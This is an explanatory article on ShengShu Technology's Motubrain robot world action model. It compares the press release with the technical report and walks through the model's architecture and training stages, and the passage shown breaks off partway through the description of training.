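# Motubrain, ShengShu Technology's world action model for robots

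## What ShengShu announced and the background to it

Motubrain is an artificial intelligence model for controlling robots. ShengShu Technology, a Chinese company known mainly for the video generator Vidu, announced it on 29 April 2026. The model is a single neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, and predicts together a video of how the scene will change over the next moments and the movements the robot should make. Researchers call such a model a world action model, or WAM. Motubrain's direct predecessor is Motus, which a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published in December 2025. ShengShu has since announced two more robot models, Motus2 in September 2026 and Motubrain 2.0 in November.

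In its press release, ShengShu Technology (2026) presented Motubrain as a unified model that replaces several task-specific systems and serves as a robot's brain. The company reported headline scores of 63.77 on WorldArena, a benchmark for predicted video, and an average of 96.0 on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. It promised that developers would no longer have to train a robot skill by skill or build a separate model for each type of robot, and that the model would learn tasks from start to finish. ShengShu also said that several robotics companies, which it did not name, were already using Motubrain in their training programmes, on hardware in industrial, commercial and home settings.

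ShengShu named Astribot, SimpleAI and Anyverse Dynamics as development partners. The joint work covers the underlying model, data supply and the fit between software and robot hardware. In June 2026 the company added a partnership with Lightwheel Intelligence on data standards and evaluation systems for world models, according to Gasgoo's *Focusing on General World Model Implementation, Lightwheel Intelligence and Shengshu AI Partner* (2026). ShengShu will have helped design any evaluation system that comes out of that agreement.

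Shortly before the announcement, ShengShu raised nearly 2 billion yuan ($293 million) in a Series B round, Dou (2026) reported on 10 April in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*. Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud computing arm, led the round, and the China Internet Investment Fund, a national strategic fund, took part. ShengShu planned to spend the money on a universal world model connecting the digital and physical worlds. The company describes Vidu as the digital half of that plan and Motubrain as the physical half.

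### The press release against the technical report

The model's developers, the Motubrain Team, published a technical report, *Motubrain* (2026), one day after the announcement. It contains the experiments, which support some of the company's claims better than others.

The best-supported claim is that one network can do several jobs. The team defined five kinds of prediction that the same trained model can make, from controlling a robot to generating plain video. They published benchmark results for two of these, robot control and video prediction from a given series of movements.

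Motubrain is meant to learn many skills without separate training for each, and it did so in simulation. The team trained one model on all 50 RoboTwin tasks at once, and the average success rate rose as the number of training tasks grew. On real robots, the training looked more traditional, with 100 recorded runs of each household task that the developers scored.

The claim that the model is "universal across robots" also needs qualification. The Motubrain Team adapted it to several humanoid robots, and each new robot required 50 to 100 recorded runs on that type of machine. That is a small number by the field's standards, but the model still had to be trained separately for each robot. All the robot recordings used in the earlier, general phase of training came from two-armed machines, so the experiments don't show how well the model would transfer to a robot with one arm or a very different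 build. ShengShu also claimed that each robot joining the "ecosystem" would make every other robot better, but the team ran no experiment to test this.

The company undersold the length of tasks its model can handle. The press release mentions sequences of up to 10 atomic actions (single steps such as grasping a bottle), compared with the two or three that other systems typically manage, but the team's cocktail-mixing test had 15. The technical report covers only household tasks, not the industrial and commercial deployments. There is some later evidence for one of the partnerships. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone reported that the developers had adapted Motubrain 2.0 to Astribot's S1 robot by November 2026.

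ShengShu's press release says that Motubrain learns through a "proprietary latent action framework", which extracts motion from unlabelled video, and that its training has three stages and a six-layer data pyramid. The technical report describes four layers and no such framework. The press release does match the older model, Motus. The Tsinghua group's public code repository, thu-ml's *Motus* (2025), lists latent actions, three training phases and a six-layer pyramid. The most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the press release took the passage from material on Motus. Where the press release and the technical report differ on how Motubrain works, the technical report is the safer guide.

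### ShengShu and the Tsinghua group

Jun Zhu, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded ShengShu in March 2023. ShengShu Technology (2026) named Yihang Luo as co-founder and chief executive in its September release on Motus2. At the time of the April announcement, the company still described itself as a specialist in multimodal large language models, with video generation as its main product. In a later release, it called itself the world's first "general world model company".

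The robot models grew out of university research by an overlapping group of people. In 2023 Fan Bao, Jun Zhu and colleagues published UniDiffuser, a method for generating two kinds of data, such as images and text, with one network. In 2024 Bao, Zhu and others published the paper on Vidu. In July 2025 Yao Feng, Hengkai Tan, Zhu and others published Vidar, an attempt to control robots using generated video. Motus followed in December 2025 and Motubrain four months later.

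The Motubrain Team lists 19 contributors, ten of whom had also co-written the Motus paper. Tan, who co-wrote both Vidar and Motus, led the Motubrain project, and Bao and Zhu advised it. Chendong Xiang worked on Vidu, Vidar, Motus and Motubrain. About 60 per cent of the company's robot team are from Tsinghua and Peking University, according to Leiphone's article *直播 25 天训出一个模型，五项登顶，一群 00 后的 Physical AI 实验* (26 November 2026), which is based on interviews with Tan and a colleague.

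The university's model, Motus, started from video and language models that Alibaba had already made public, whereas the company's Motubrain starts from ShengShu's own Vidu. Motus was also released through academic channels, with open code and *Motus* on the programme of CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference, while Motubrain was released as a company product with a technical report. Because the two teams overlap, Motubrain results that agree with Motus results are not independent confirmation of them.

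### The basic terms

In one of its real-world tests, the team instructs a two-armed humanoid to put cut flowers in a vase and then spray them with water. The left hand has to pick up each flower in turn, carry it over the vase and lower the stem through the opening.

The software that turns what the cameras record into movements is the robot's *policy*. Write $o_t$ for the camera images at moment $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a_{t+1:t+k}$ for the next $k$ actions. A policy is then a probability distribution

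$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

which reads: the probability of these actions, given these images and this instruction. It is a distribution because many different movements would get the flower into the vase. Each action is a small set of numbers, for instance the position and rotation of the hand and how far the gripper is open. The $k$ actions that the model predicts in one go form an *action chunk*. One chunk might take the hand part of the way from the table to the vase. The robot carries out some or all of it, the cameras supply new images, and the model predicts the next chunk.

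The same movement corresponds to different numbers on different robots. A humanoid with long arms and a camera in its head has a different *embodiment* from a pair of short arms bolted to a bench, and a policy trained on the first will usually fail on the second without further training. A *trajectory* is one recorded run of a task, with its images and actions. *Post-training* is the further training on trajectories from the target robot.

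Most recent policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, and training it to output actions. The best-known examples include π0 and π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence. ShengShu's press release compares Motubrain with π0.5. VLAs inherit a broad knowledge of objects and words, so a VLA asked for the red tulip can tell it from the yellow one. The Motubrain Team attributes their weakness to the pretraining data. Still pictures with captions show what a tulip looks like but carry little information about how the stem bends when a gripper closes on it, or how the flower tips if the hand lets go too early. A VLA has to learn this from robot trajectories, which are scarce because a person normally has to steer the robot through each one.

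A *world model* predicts what happens next. Given the present images and a planned series of actions, it produces the images that should follow:

$$p(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, a_{t+1:t+k}).$$

If the plan is to open the gripper above the vase, a good world model shows the flower dropping in, and if the hand is three centimetres too far left, it shows the flower landing on the table. An *inverse dynamics model* works in the other direction. From a sequence of images it infers the actions that produced them:

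$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_{t:t+k}).$$

Shown a clip of the hand moving from table to vase, it returns the movements that the arm must have made.

A single colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and a few seconds of video from three cameras run to many millions. To keep the computation manageable, a separate network first compresses each image or short stretch of video into a much smaller code, called a *latent*, from which it can restore the picture. The main model works on these latents and generates them by *denoising*. It starts with random numbers in the shape of the video latent, estimates how they would have to change to look more like real video of the flower and the vase, shifts them slightly in that direction, and repeats. Each pass is one denoising step. The model can generate actions the same way, starting with a random list of hand positions and gradually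 turning it into a smooth reach. This shared procedure makes it practical to generate video and actions in one network.

### Making the video first and the actions second

Video generators offered a way around the shortage of robot trajectories. A model like Vidu has learned from internet videos in which things fall, bend, pour and collide, and people handle objects in many ways. These videos didn't need to be labeled with robot actions. From about 2023, researchers therefore tried to control robots with generated video, and Vidar is the Tsinghua group's version of this approach.

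The method has two stages. In the first, a video generator takes the current camera image and the instruction and produces a clip of the robot doing the task, sampled from $p(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell)$. In the flower example, the clip shows the robot's left hand picking up the branch and lowering it into the vase. In the second stage, an inverse dynamics model infers the arm movements that would produce the clip, and the robot carries them out. This split is attractive because the video generator supplies the knowledge of how tasks unfold, so the inverse dynamics model only has to learn how this one robot's movements look on camera. It can learn that from any footage of the robot moving, whatever the task.

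The second stage treats the predicted video as accurate, even when it is wrong. The Motubrain Team says that small mistakes in the video grow over time and make the actions inaccurate. Suppose each predicted step places the stem another two millimetres too far left. After ten steps, the stem in the video is two centimetres off, enough to miss a narrow vase. The inverse dynamics model then correctly translates the video into a movement that misses. New camera images after each chunk limit the error, but they do not help within a chunk, and a grasp can fail in a fraction of a second.

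Training the two models separately adds to the problem. Training rewards a video generator for clips that resemble real ones across the whole picture. A slightly blurred fingertip covers few pixels and barely counts, yet its position decides whether the gripper closes on the stem or beside it. Nothing in the generator's training gives extra weight to the details that the inverse dynamics model will depend on. The inverse dynamics model has learned from real footage and may perform poorly on the artefacts in generated footage.

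A world action model is meant to keep what video teaches and avoid this hand-over. The network learns to predict the future images and the actions together,

$$p(o_{t+1:t+k}, a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

so that errors in the movements count during training alongside errors in the pictures. For the flower, the model generates the film of the stem entering the vase and the movement of the hand at the same time, each adjusting to the other. The developers of Motubrain expect a second benefit from this, which they call the core source of the model's intelligence: training can draw on internet video without actions, on recordings from different robots and on robot movements without any stated task, where a VLA depends mainly on complete trajectories with images, instruction and actions.

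Their stronger claim, that a WAM "avoids the cascading errors" of sequential video prediction, goes further than the argument supports. A joint model can also predict a wrong future, and actions that depend on it will be wrong too. The design does remove the separate translation step, but experiments are needed to show how much that helps. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford framework for building and comparing world action models, includes both models that predict the images first and models that generate images and actions together. Its developers point out that existing systems differ in base model, data and training recipe all at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a difference in results.

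ShengShu was also not the first to build a WAM, although the press release refers to an "industry first" in generative video for robotics. The Motubrain Team cites eight earlier works on WAMs, including its own Motus.

### What is open to inspection

Outsiders can test Motus because the thu-ml repository has offered its training code and trained weights since 16 December 2025. The model has about 8 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with a little over 24 gigabytes of memory if the user processes the text instructions in advance.

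Motubrain is much less open. OpenMOSS's *MotuBrain*, a detailed reading guide to the 1 May 2026 version of the technical report, reports that a search found no official code or model download. The technical report gives the address of a GitHub repository under ShengShu's name, but it is unclear whether the repository holds working code or weights. In August, the Motus Team's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, offered three versions of Motus and a copy of π0.5 for comparison, all from December 2025, but nothing from Motubrain.

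The technical report does not contain enough information to rebuild the model. According to OpenMOSS, it omits the number of parameters, the amount and mixture of the pretraining data, and most details of the control software on the real robots, including the rules for deciding when an attempt had failed. The published scores for the April model therefore rest on the developers' own account and the benchmarks' public leaderboards.

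ShengShu has promised to be more open with Motubrain 2.0. On 21 October 2026 it began livestreaming the model's training and said it would soon open-source the model, according to TMTPost's *生数科技Motubrain 2.0开启为期半月的训练全流程直播*. When Leiphone covered the finished model on 26 November, the release was still described as coming "soon". Tan told the outlet that developers would be able to run the weights on two robots, the Astribot S1 and AgileX's PiPER arm, without task-specific training, and that the team had not yet had time to adapt the model to other robots.

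## How one network predicts both video and action

Motubrain's network combines two older ideas. UniDiffuser is a training method that lets one model switch between several kinds of prediction without retraining. A Mixture-of-Transformers is a network layout in which text, video and actions each have their own weights and exchange information at fixed points. Motus had already combined the two, and Motubrain keeps that combination but replaces most of the parts around it.

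### Five predictions from one set of weights

The Motubrain Team trained the network to represent five probability distributions. As before, $o$ stands for camera images, $a$ for actions and $\ell$ for the written instruction.

| Mode | Distribution | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action policy | $p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell)$ | Present images, instruction | The next $k$ actions |
| World model | $p(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, a_{t+1:t+k})$ | Present images, planned actions | The video that should follow |
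| Inverse dynamics | $p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_{t:t+k})$ | Present and later images | The actions that produced them |
| Video generation | $p(o_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell)$ | Present images, instruction | A video of the task |
| Joint prediction | $p(o_{t+1:t+k}, a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell)$ | Present images, instruction | Video and actions together |

The technical report labels the action policy "VLA" because it has the same inputs and outputs as a vision-language-action model. The label doesn't mean that Motubrain contains a vision-language model.

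The five distributions are closely related. Write $o'$ for the future images and $a'$ for the future actions. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint prediction:

$$p(o', a' \mid o_t, \ell) = p(o' \mid o_t, \ell)\, p(a' \mid o_t, o', \ell) = p(a' \mid o_t, \ell)\, p(o' \mid o_t, a', \ell).$$

The middle expression describes a video generator followed by an inverse dynamics model, the two-stage method Vidar used. The expression on the right describes a policy followed by a world model. In theory, the two-stage method and joint prediction target the same distribution, so perfect versions of both would control a robot equally well. Any advantage of joint prediction has to come from how imperfect networks learn.

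The formulas for the world model and inverse dynamics leave out the instruction because it adds little once the movements or the later images are known. The Tsinghua group still gave Motus the instruction in all five modes, according to the Motus paper.

A model that could only generate matching pairs of video and movement would be awkward to use for the other four jobs. To predict what follows from a planned movement, for example, a developer would have to generate many pairs and keep the few whose movement matched the plan, a search that UniDiffuser avoids.

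### A separate noise level for video and for actions

Motubrain generates both video and actions by denoising, and it learns how to denoise through *flow matching*. Training starts with a real example $x$, such as a recorded action chunk, and a set of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same shape. The training program mixes the two:

$$x^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\,\epsilon.$$

The noise level $\tau$ runs from 0, where the example is clean, to 1, where only noise is left. As $\tau$ grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from the data $x$ to the noise $\epsilon$, with velocity $\epsilon - x$. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and estimates this velocity.

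Suppose one number in the chunk is the sideways position of the hand, 0.12 metres, and the random number drawn for it is 0.90. At a noise level of 0.5, the network receives 0.51, and the correct velocity is 0.78. Subtracting half of 0.78 from 0.51 gives 0.12 again. When the robot is working, the clean number is unknown, and many different clean numbers could have produced the same noisy input. The network's best estimate is an average over them, so denoising takes several short steps (ten in Motus).

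Ordinary flow matching uses one noise level for each training example. UniDiffuser, by Bao, Zhu and their colleagues, gave each of two kinds of data its own level. Motus and Motubrain apply this to video and actions, drawing a separate noise level for each. The video may be almost clean while the actions are mostly noise, or the reverse. The network receives both levels as inputs, so it can learn how much to rely on the video and how much on the actions.

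This is enough to produce all five modes. Let $x_v$ be the future video in compressed form, $x_a$ the action chunk, and $\tau_v$ and $\tau_a$ their noise levels. Training penalises the squared error, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average over everything compatible with the input. For the video, the best possible velocity is therefore

$$u_v^{*} = \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_v - x_v \;\middle|\; x_v^{\tau_v},\, x_a^{\tau_a},\, o_t,\, \ell\right].$$

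If $\tau_a = 0$, the network receives the actual movements as a condition, and the formula gives the right direction for a video in which the robot makes exactly those movements. If $\tau_a = 1$, the network receives random numbers unrelated to the recording. These don't affect the average, so the formula gives the right direction for a video when the movements are unknown. The same holds when video and actions are swapped.

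The Motus paper gives the settings for each mode:

| Mode | Noise level of the video | Noise level of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Action policy | Stays at 1 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| World model | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| Inverse dynamics | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Video generation | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 1 |
| Joint prediction | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 in step with the video |

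The current image stays clean in every mode. The argument about averages applies to a perfectly trained network. A real network must learn the whole range of combinations with limited capacity, and may handle some better than others.

### The flower task in three modes

Suppose the robot's left hand has just picked up the first branch and is holding it beside the vase. Motus predicts 1.6 seconds at a time, as 8 video frames and 48 actions, and this example assumes the same chunk length.

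To use the network as a policy, the control program gives it the present camera images and the instruction to put the flowers in the vase. The program fills the places of the 8 future frames with random numbers and keeps $\tau_v$ at 1, so the network never produces a picture of the result. The 48 actions also start as random numbers, but the program lowers $\tau_a$ from 1 to 0. After the first steps, the hand positions lead roughly towards the vase. By the last step, they form a smooth path for lifting the branch and carrying it over the opening.

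To use Motubrain as a world model, a developer enters 48 planned actions and sets $\tau_a = 0$. Only the video starts as noise, and $\tau_v$ falls from 1 to 0. If the plan lowers the branch over the vase's opening, the finished frames should show the stem inside it. The developer can then run the network again from the same image with a different plan and compare the outcomes.

For inverse dynamics, the 8 future frames are already known, for example from a recording of the robot that lacks joint data. The developer enters these frames without noise, with $\tau_v = 0$, and lowers $\tau_a$ from 1 to 0. The model then produces the series of hand movements that best matches the recording.

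In joint prediction, the model starts with noise for both the video and the action, and lowers both noise levels together. Halfway through, it has a blurred video of the branch near the vase and a rough path for the hand, and each step adjusts both.

The Tsinghua group tested Motus in several of these modes. On RoboTwin's randomised scenes, it succeeded in 87.0 per cent of attempts with joint prediction and in 83.9 per cent as a plain policy. The same trained model produced both scores, so generating the video alongside the movements appears to have helped a little.

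In inverse dynamics mode, Motus had a mean squared error of 0.014 over 100 samples, against 0.044 and 0.122 for two smaller networks that the group trained for comparison. The comparison favored Motus because it also received the later images, while the other two networks had to predict the coming movements from the present image alone. For the world model mode, the group published measures of image quality but did not report any for a competing model on the same recordings.

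When the team tunes Motubrain to control a robot, it stops the video half of the network from using the action half to save computing time. Motubrain then loses one of its modes, because a planned movement can no longer change the predicted video. The WorldArena benchmark requires that mode, so the team presumably trained a version with a different setting for it, although the technical report doesn't describe one.

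The policy mode also has a practical drawback, because at every step the network has to process the places reserved for future video, even though they hold only noise. *RealtimeWAM* (2026), an attempt to speed up this kind of model, describes more recent models that leave these places out. Those models pass the present image and the instruction through the video part of the network once, and generate the actions from the stored results.

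### The training losses

During training, the network outputs one velocity estimate for the video, $u_v$, and one for the actions, $u_a$. The training program compares each with the correct value:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| u_v - (\epsilon_v - x_v) \big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_a = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| u_a - (\epsilon_a - x_a) \big\|^2.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over recordings, random numbers and noise levels. The program then adds the two losses and adjusts the network's weights to make the sum smaller:

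$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_v\, \mathcal{L}_v + \lambda_a\, \mathcal{L}_a.$$

The factors $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_a$ determine how much errors in the predicted video count relative to errors in the predicted action. Motus adds the two losses without weighting them. The technical report on Motubrain introduces the factors but doesn't give their values, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to find them by trial.

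The balance matters because the video half contains far more numbers than the action half. *XGenAct* (2026), a robot model built on the same 5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 as Motus, gives the figures for its video encoder. A clip of 41 colour frames at 512 by 512 pixels holds about 32 million numbers. The encoder merges each group of four frames after the first and shrinks height and width by a factor of 16, which leaves a grid of 11 by 32 by 32 cells with 48 numbers in each, or about 541,000 numbers. A chunk of 48 actions for a two-armed robot, at 14 numbers per action, has 672. If the squared errors were simply summed, the video would outweigh the actions by about 800 to one. Motubrain instead averages the squared errors within each half, so the balance depends on the two factors rather than on size.

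Separate losses also let a model learn from incomplete recordings. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026), a model trained on recordings from hand-held grippers, uses the same two losses but omits the action loss for any sample without recorded actions. Motubrain's developers simply used the video loss alone in the first stage of their robot training.

### Three streams that meet in attention

Motubrain is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language and video models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

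For attention, each token produces three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The token then takes in the average of the values under those weights. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ for the length of a query, the calculation is

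$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

In this way, an action token for the moment the gripper opens can draw heavily on the video tokens that cover the mouth of the vase and very little on those that cover the wall behind it.

A Mixture-of-Transformers has a separate set of weights for each kind of token, whereas an ordinary transformer applies the same weights to every token. Researchers call each set a *stream* or an *expert*. The video and action streams each compute the queries, keys and values for their own tokens and do their own feed-forward processing. The two kinds of token interact only in the attention calculation. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes another robot model with this layout, in which the streams share the attention calculation but no weights. Its developers chose the layout so that the video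 stream could keep what it had learned about generating video while a smaller action stream learned control.

The video and action streams can use tokens of different sizes as long as their queries and keys are the same size. *StreamingWAM* (2026) has 30 pairs of layers, with 3,072 numbers in each video token and 1,024 in each action token. Before attention, the action stream expands its queries, keys and values to 3,072 numbers each, divided among 24 parallel attention calculations of 128 numbers. Motus's action stream also has 1,024 numbers per token, 30 layers and 24 parallel attention calculations.

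Other developers combine video and actions differently. XGenAct draws actions as pictures by marking three points in the camera image at each moment to show the gripper's position and orientation. The network can then treat the movements as another video and needs no action stream, but the points have to be converted back into motor commands. NVIDIA uses a single Mixture-of-Transformers for language, images, video, sound and actions in Cosmos 3, a family of models meant to replace vision-language models, video generators, simulators and world action models.

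Motubrain has three streams, for text, video and actions. It takes as input the text tokens, the current image compressed by Vidu's encoder, the noisy future video and the noisy actions. The current image replaces the first video frame and guides the rest.

The text stream serves only as a condition. The video and action tokens can attend to its tokens, but the network doesn't predict text, and the training loss has no term for it. Many similar models have no text stream. In *OpenWAM*, for example, the instruction enters the video and action streams through a separate attention step. The Motubrain Team argues that giving text its own stream ties the meaning of an instruction more closely to the movements and makes the robot better at following it. This is plausible, since the text tokens pass through every layer with the others. The team didn't publish a comparison with a version without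 the text stream, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The length of the video determines the number of action tokens. If the encoder merges $m$ video frames into one compressed frame, and the robot takes $f$ actions per video frame, then each compressed frame comes with $f \times m$ action tokens. The RoboTwin experiments used 5 video frames per second and 10 actions per second, so $f = 2$. With an encoder that merges four frames, as Wan 2.2's does, there would be eight actions per compressed frame. The technical report doesn't give the value of $m$ for Vidu's encoder.

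Video tokens usually still outnumber action tokens by a wide margin. OpenWAM's networks predict four compressed frames of 32 tokens each alongside 16 actions, or eight video tokens for every action. The Tsinghua group argued that when video tokens far outnumber action tokens in the shared attention, a model becomes too specialised in predicting video and gives too little weight to actions. In Motus, the group therefore used only one video frame for every six actions.

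### Joining video and action in the middle layers

The streams share attention in every layer in Motus, StreamingWAM and AW-0, the model presented in *Agentic World Action Models* (2026). AW-0 also adds a stream that writes small programs to plan the robot's skills. Motubrain, following an earlier design named HBridge, lets video and action tokens share attention only in the middle half of the layers. The two streams work separately in the bottom quarter, nearest the input, and the top quarter, nearest the output, so a diagram of them looks like the letter H.

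The team gives two reasons for sharing information between the streams only in the middle layers. The layers near the input and output handle details relevant to only one stream, such as the texture of a petal or the exact angle of a wrist, and sharing them would burden the other stream with irrelevant information. The middle layers handle more abstract content that both streams need, such as where the vase is and what the hand is about to do.

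The other reason is to reduce computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so a shared layer with $V$ video tokens and $A$ action tokens makes $(V+A)^2$ comparisons. A layer that handles the two types separately makes $V^2 + A^2$, which saves $2VA$. With OpenWAM's 128 video and 16 action tokens, this saves about 20 per cent of the comparisons in each separated layer, or 10 per cent over the whole network if half the layers are separated. With equal numbers of tokens, the saving would be 50 per cent per separated layer. Since video tokens outnumber action tokens in practice, and attention is only part of the computation, H-bridge can improve speed only modestly. It also changed the success rate in simulation by less than one percentage point.

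### Adding cameras by shifting positions

Humanoid robots usually carry several cameras, often one in the head and one on each wrist. The number and arrangement vary, which is a problem for a model that should learn from many different robots.

Attention does not account for a token's position on its own, so a transformer needs a way to mark it. Motubrain uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. In the three-dimensional version for video, each token has a position in time, a row and a column.

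Vidu's encoder compresses the images from each camera separately, and Motubrain places all the tokens in one sequence. To distinguish the cameras, the network adds a different offset to each camera's row and column positions. For example, if a compressed frame were 20 tokens wide, the head camera might occupy columns 0 to 19, the left wrist camera columns 100 to 119 and the right wrist camera columns 200 to 219. The network doesn't offset the time positions, so tokens that show the gripper opening have the same time position in all three views. Adding a fourth camera requires only another offset, with no change to the network.

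StreamingWAM appears to handle several cameras by tiling their images into one picture. Two images go side by side, and three form either a column or one large image above two smaller ones. This works well for one robot, but a robot with a different set of cameras needs a new layout. Motubrain's method is more flexible, which helps when the training data come from many kinds of robot.

An offset marks which camera a token belongs to, but not where that camera is. If a technician remounts the wrist camera at a different angle, the position codes stay the same, and the network has to infer the change from the images. XGenAct uses a richer code that describes the camera's line of sight in space for every point in the image. This requires knowing each camera's exact position, which many robot recordings don't include. Motubrain's design accepts any number of cameras, as the Motubrain Team claims,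 but the team published no experiment comparing different numbers. Each extra camera also adds tokens, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

### What Motubrain changed from Motus

Before Motus, Chuning Zhu and colleagues had combined the five prediction modes in a 2025 model called Unified World Models. According to the Motus paper, that model joins image and action tokens into one sequence and passes it through a single stack of layers with shared weights. The Tsinghua group objected that models of this kind are trained from scratch or with limited pretraining, so they lack either a vision-language model's knowledge of objects and words or a video generator's knowledge of motion.

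Motus's separate streams were the group's answer to this. A developer can place an existing video generator in one stream and leave its structure intact, which is hard to do in a single stack that has to handle actions from the start. Motus has four parts:

- Wan 2.2 5B, Alibaba's video generator, with 5.00 billion parameters, forms the video stream.
- Qwen3-VL-2B, Alibaba's vision-language model, with 2.13 billion parameters, interprets the camera image and the instruction.
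- An understanding stream with 254 million parameters takes the output of Qwen3-VL's last layer and brings it into the shared attention.
- An action stream with 642 million parameters generates the movements.

The two models from Alibaba account for almost nine-tenths of Motus's 8 billion parameters. The group chose Qwen3-VL because it can locate objects precisely and judge how they are arranged in space. The group didn't test Motus against Unified World Models, so its case for separate streams rests on the argument about pretraining and on Motus's results against other kinds of model.

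| | Motus | Motubrain |
|---|---|---|
| Video model at the start | Wan 2.2 5B | Vidu |
| Streams | Understanding, video, action | Text, video, action |
| Source of the understanding or text stream | Output of Qwen3-VL-2B for image and instruction | Text tokens |
| Shared attention between video and action | All layers | Middle half of the layers |
| Losses | Equal weight | Weighted sum |

The largest change from Motus is that Motubrain has no vision-language model. In Motus, Qwen3-VL had learned from captioned pictures to tell a kettle from a vase, and it passed this information to the other streams. Motubrain's third stream carries only text, so the link between the word "vase" and the object on the table has to come from the video stream, and therefore mainly from Vidu, which learned to generate videos from written descriptions. The team presents the text stream as an improvement in following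 instructions. It also makes the model simpler, because no second large network has to run before the streams can start.

Because Motubrain starts from Vidu instead of Wan, ShengShu can improve the base model along with its video product. The technical report doesn't compare the two as starting points. Motubrain also replaces latent actions, the motion codes that Motus learned from unlabelled video, with one format for the hand movements of all robots.

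Many parts changed at once, so it is unclear which changes improved Motubrain's results. The team isolated the effect of H-bridge, but not the effects of the text stream, the camera offsets or the new video model.

### The fourth stream in Motubrain 2.0

Motubrain 2.0 again builds on Vidu and has 20 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Motus. Leiphone describes the network as a transformer with four streams (text, video, actions and 3D geometry) and built-in support for several cameras and depth.

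A colour image shows an object's direction but not its distance. In the head camera's image, a stem held just in front of the vase can cover almost the same pixels as one held directly over the opening. A video model can predict a convincing picture in either case, but the hand needs to move differently. Several cameras reduce the ambiguity if the network has learned how their views fit together. A geometry stream lets the network represent distances and shapes directly.

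Leiphone's account is only an outline, but two other recent models illustrate the main options. Spatial-UMI-Dream adds depth to the colour video rather than adding a stream, so the video stream predicts how far away each point is as well as what it looks like. *Magic-W0* (2026) is closer to Motubrain 2.0 in overall design, with a separate 3D stream alongside a semantic stream, an action stream and a vision-language model. In each block of its network, three layers work within the streams and one exchanges information between them. The 3D stream predicts the scene based on the actions under consideration, and the action stream uses that prediction in turn.

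Adding depth to the video is simpler and needs few new parameters, but a separate stream can specialise in geometry and let the video stream work as it did in Vidu. Motus kept actions in their own stream for the same reason, and Motubrain 2.0 extends this approach to a fourth kind of data.

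## How the model is trained, from internet video to a particular robot

Motubrain's video stream can learn from any video of things moving. The action stream needs recordings that include a robot's own movements, which are much scarcer. The Motubrain Team therefore trains the two streams one after the other, and each step uses data that are scarcer and closer to the robot's eventual work.

### Four levels of data

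The team describes its data as a pyramid. The bottom level is internet video, which ShengShu used to train Vidu. These videos cover a very wide range of objects and events, but a typical clip contains no robot and is filmed from several metres away.

The second level is first-person video of people using their hands. A head-mounted camera films someone arranging flowers from roughly the angle of a humanoid's head camera, with both hands in view. The hands don't look like grippers, but the stems bend and slip as they would in a gripper.

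The third level contains recordings from many two-armed robots working on different tasks in different places. These include the robots' actions as well as the video. The top level contains recordings from the target robot alone, with its own arms, cameras and surroundings.

The technical report, *Motubrain*, gives data efficiency as the main reason for this order. If the model has already learned from the lower levels how flowers, vases and grippers behave, it only has to learn what is specific to one robot from the few recordings at the top. The team didn't publish the size of any level.

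### Stage 1: only the video stream learns

Robot training starts from Vidu's trained weights. In the first stage, the team updates only the video stream, using the first-person videos and the robot recordings. They use only the video loss and ignore the robots' actions. The action stream already exists but keeps its random initial weights.

Vidu can generate a convincing clip of a person with a bunch of flowers, but it has been trained on much less video of two grippers passing a stem between them, filmed from a camera between the robot's shoulders. The first stage is meant to close this gap. It uses only the images, so video of a person contributes in the same way as video of a robot.

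In half of the training examples, the team deliberately damages the conditioning image, the current camera view. If $z_0$ is the latent of this image and $\epsilon$ a set of random numbers, the network receives

$$\tilde z_0 = s\,z_0 + (1-s)\,\epsilon,$$

where the training program draws $s$ evenly from the range 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.80 and the random number is −0.50. With $s = 0.7$ the network receives 0.41, and with $s = 0.3$ it receives −0.11. If the latent and the noise vary by about the same amount, noise accounts for roughly 16 per cent of the variance at the mild end and 84 per cent at the severe end.

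The team took this technique from LingBot-VA, an earlier world action model. A working robot's images are often poor because the arm's motion blurs them or a sleeve covers half the vase. A network trained only on clean images can learn to depend on small details that are missing from poor ones. The added noise forces it to rely more on the broad layout of the scene. However, random noise in a latent only roughly approximates blur or a blocked view, and the team published no experiment that isolates the noise's effect.

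Throughout pretraining, the program also randomly omits auxiliary camera views with a probability of 0.1. This gives the model some practice with missing views, which helps when robots have different numbers of cameras.

### Stage 2: only the action stream learns

In the second stage, the team freezes the video stream and trains the action stream on the recordings from two-armed robots. It leaves out the first-person human videos because they don't include robot actions.

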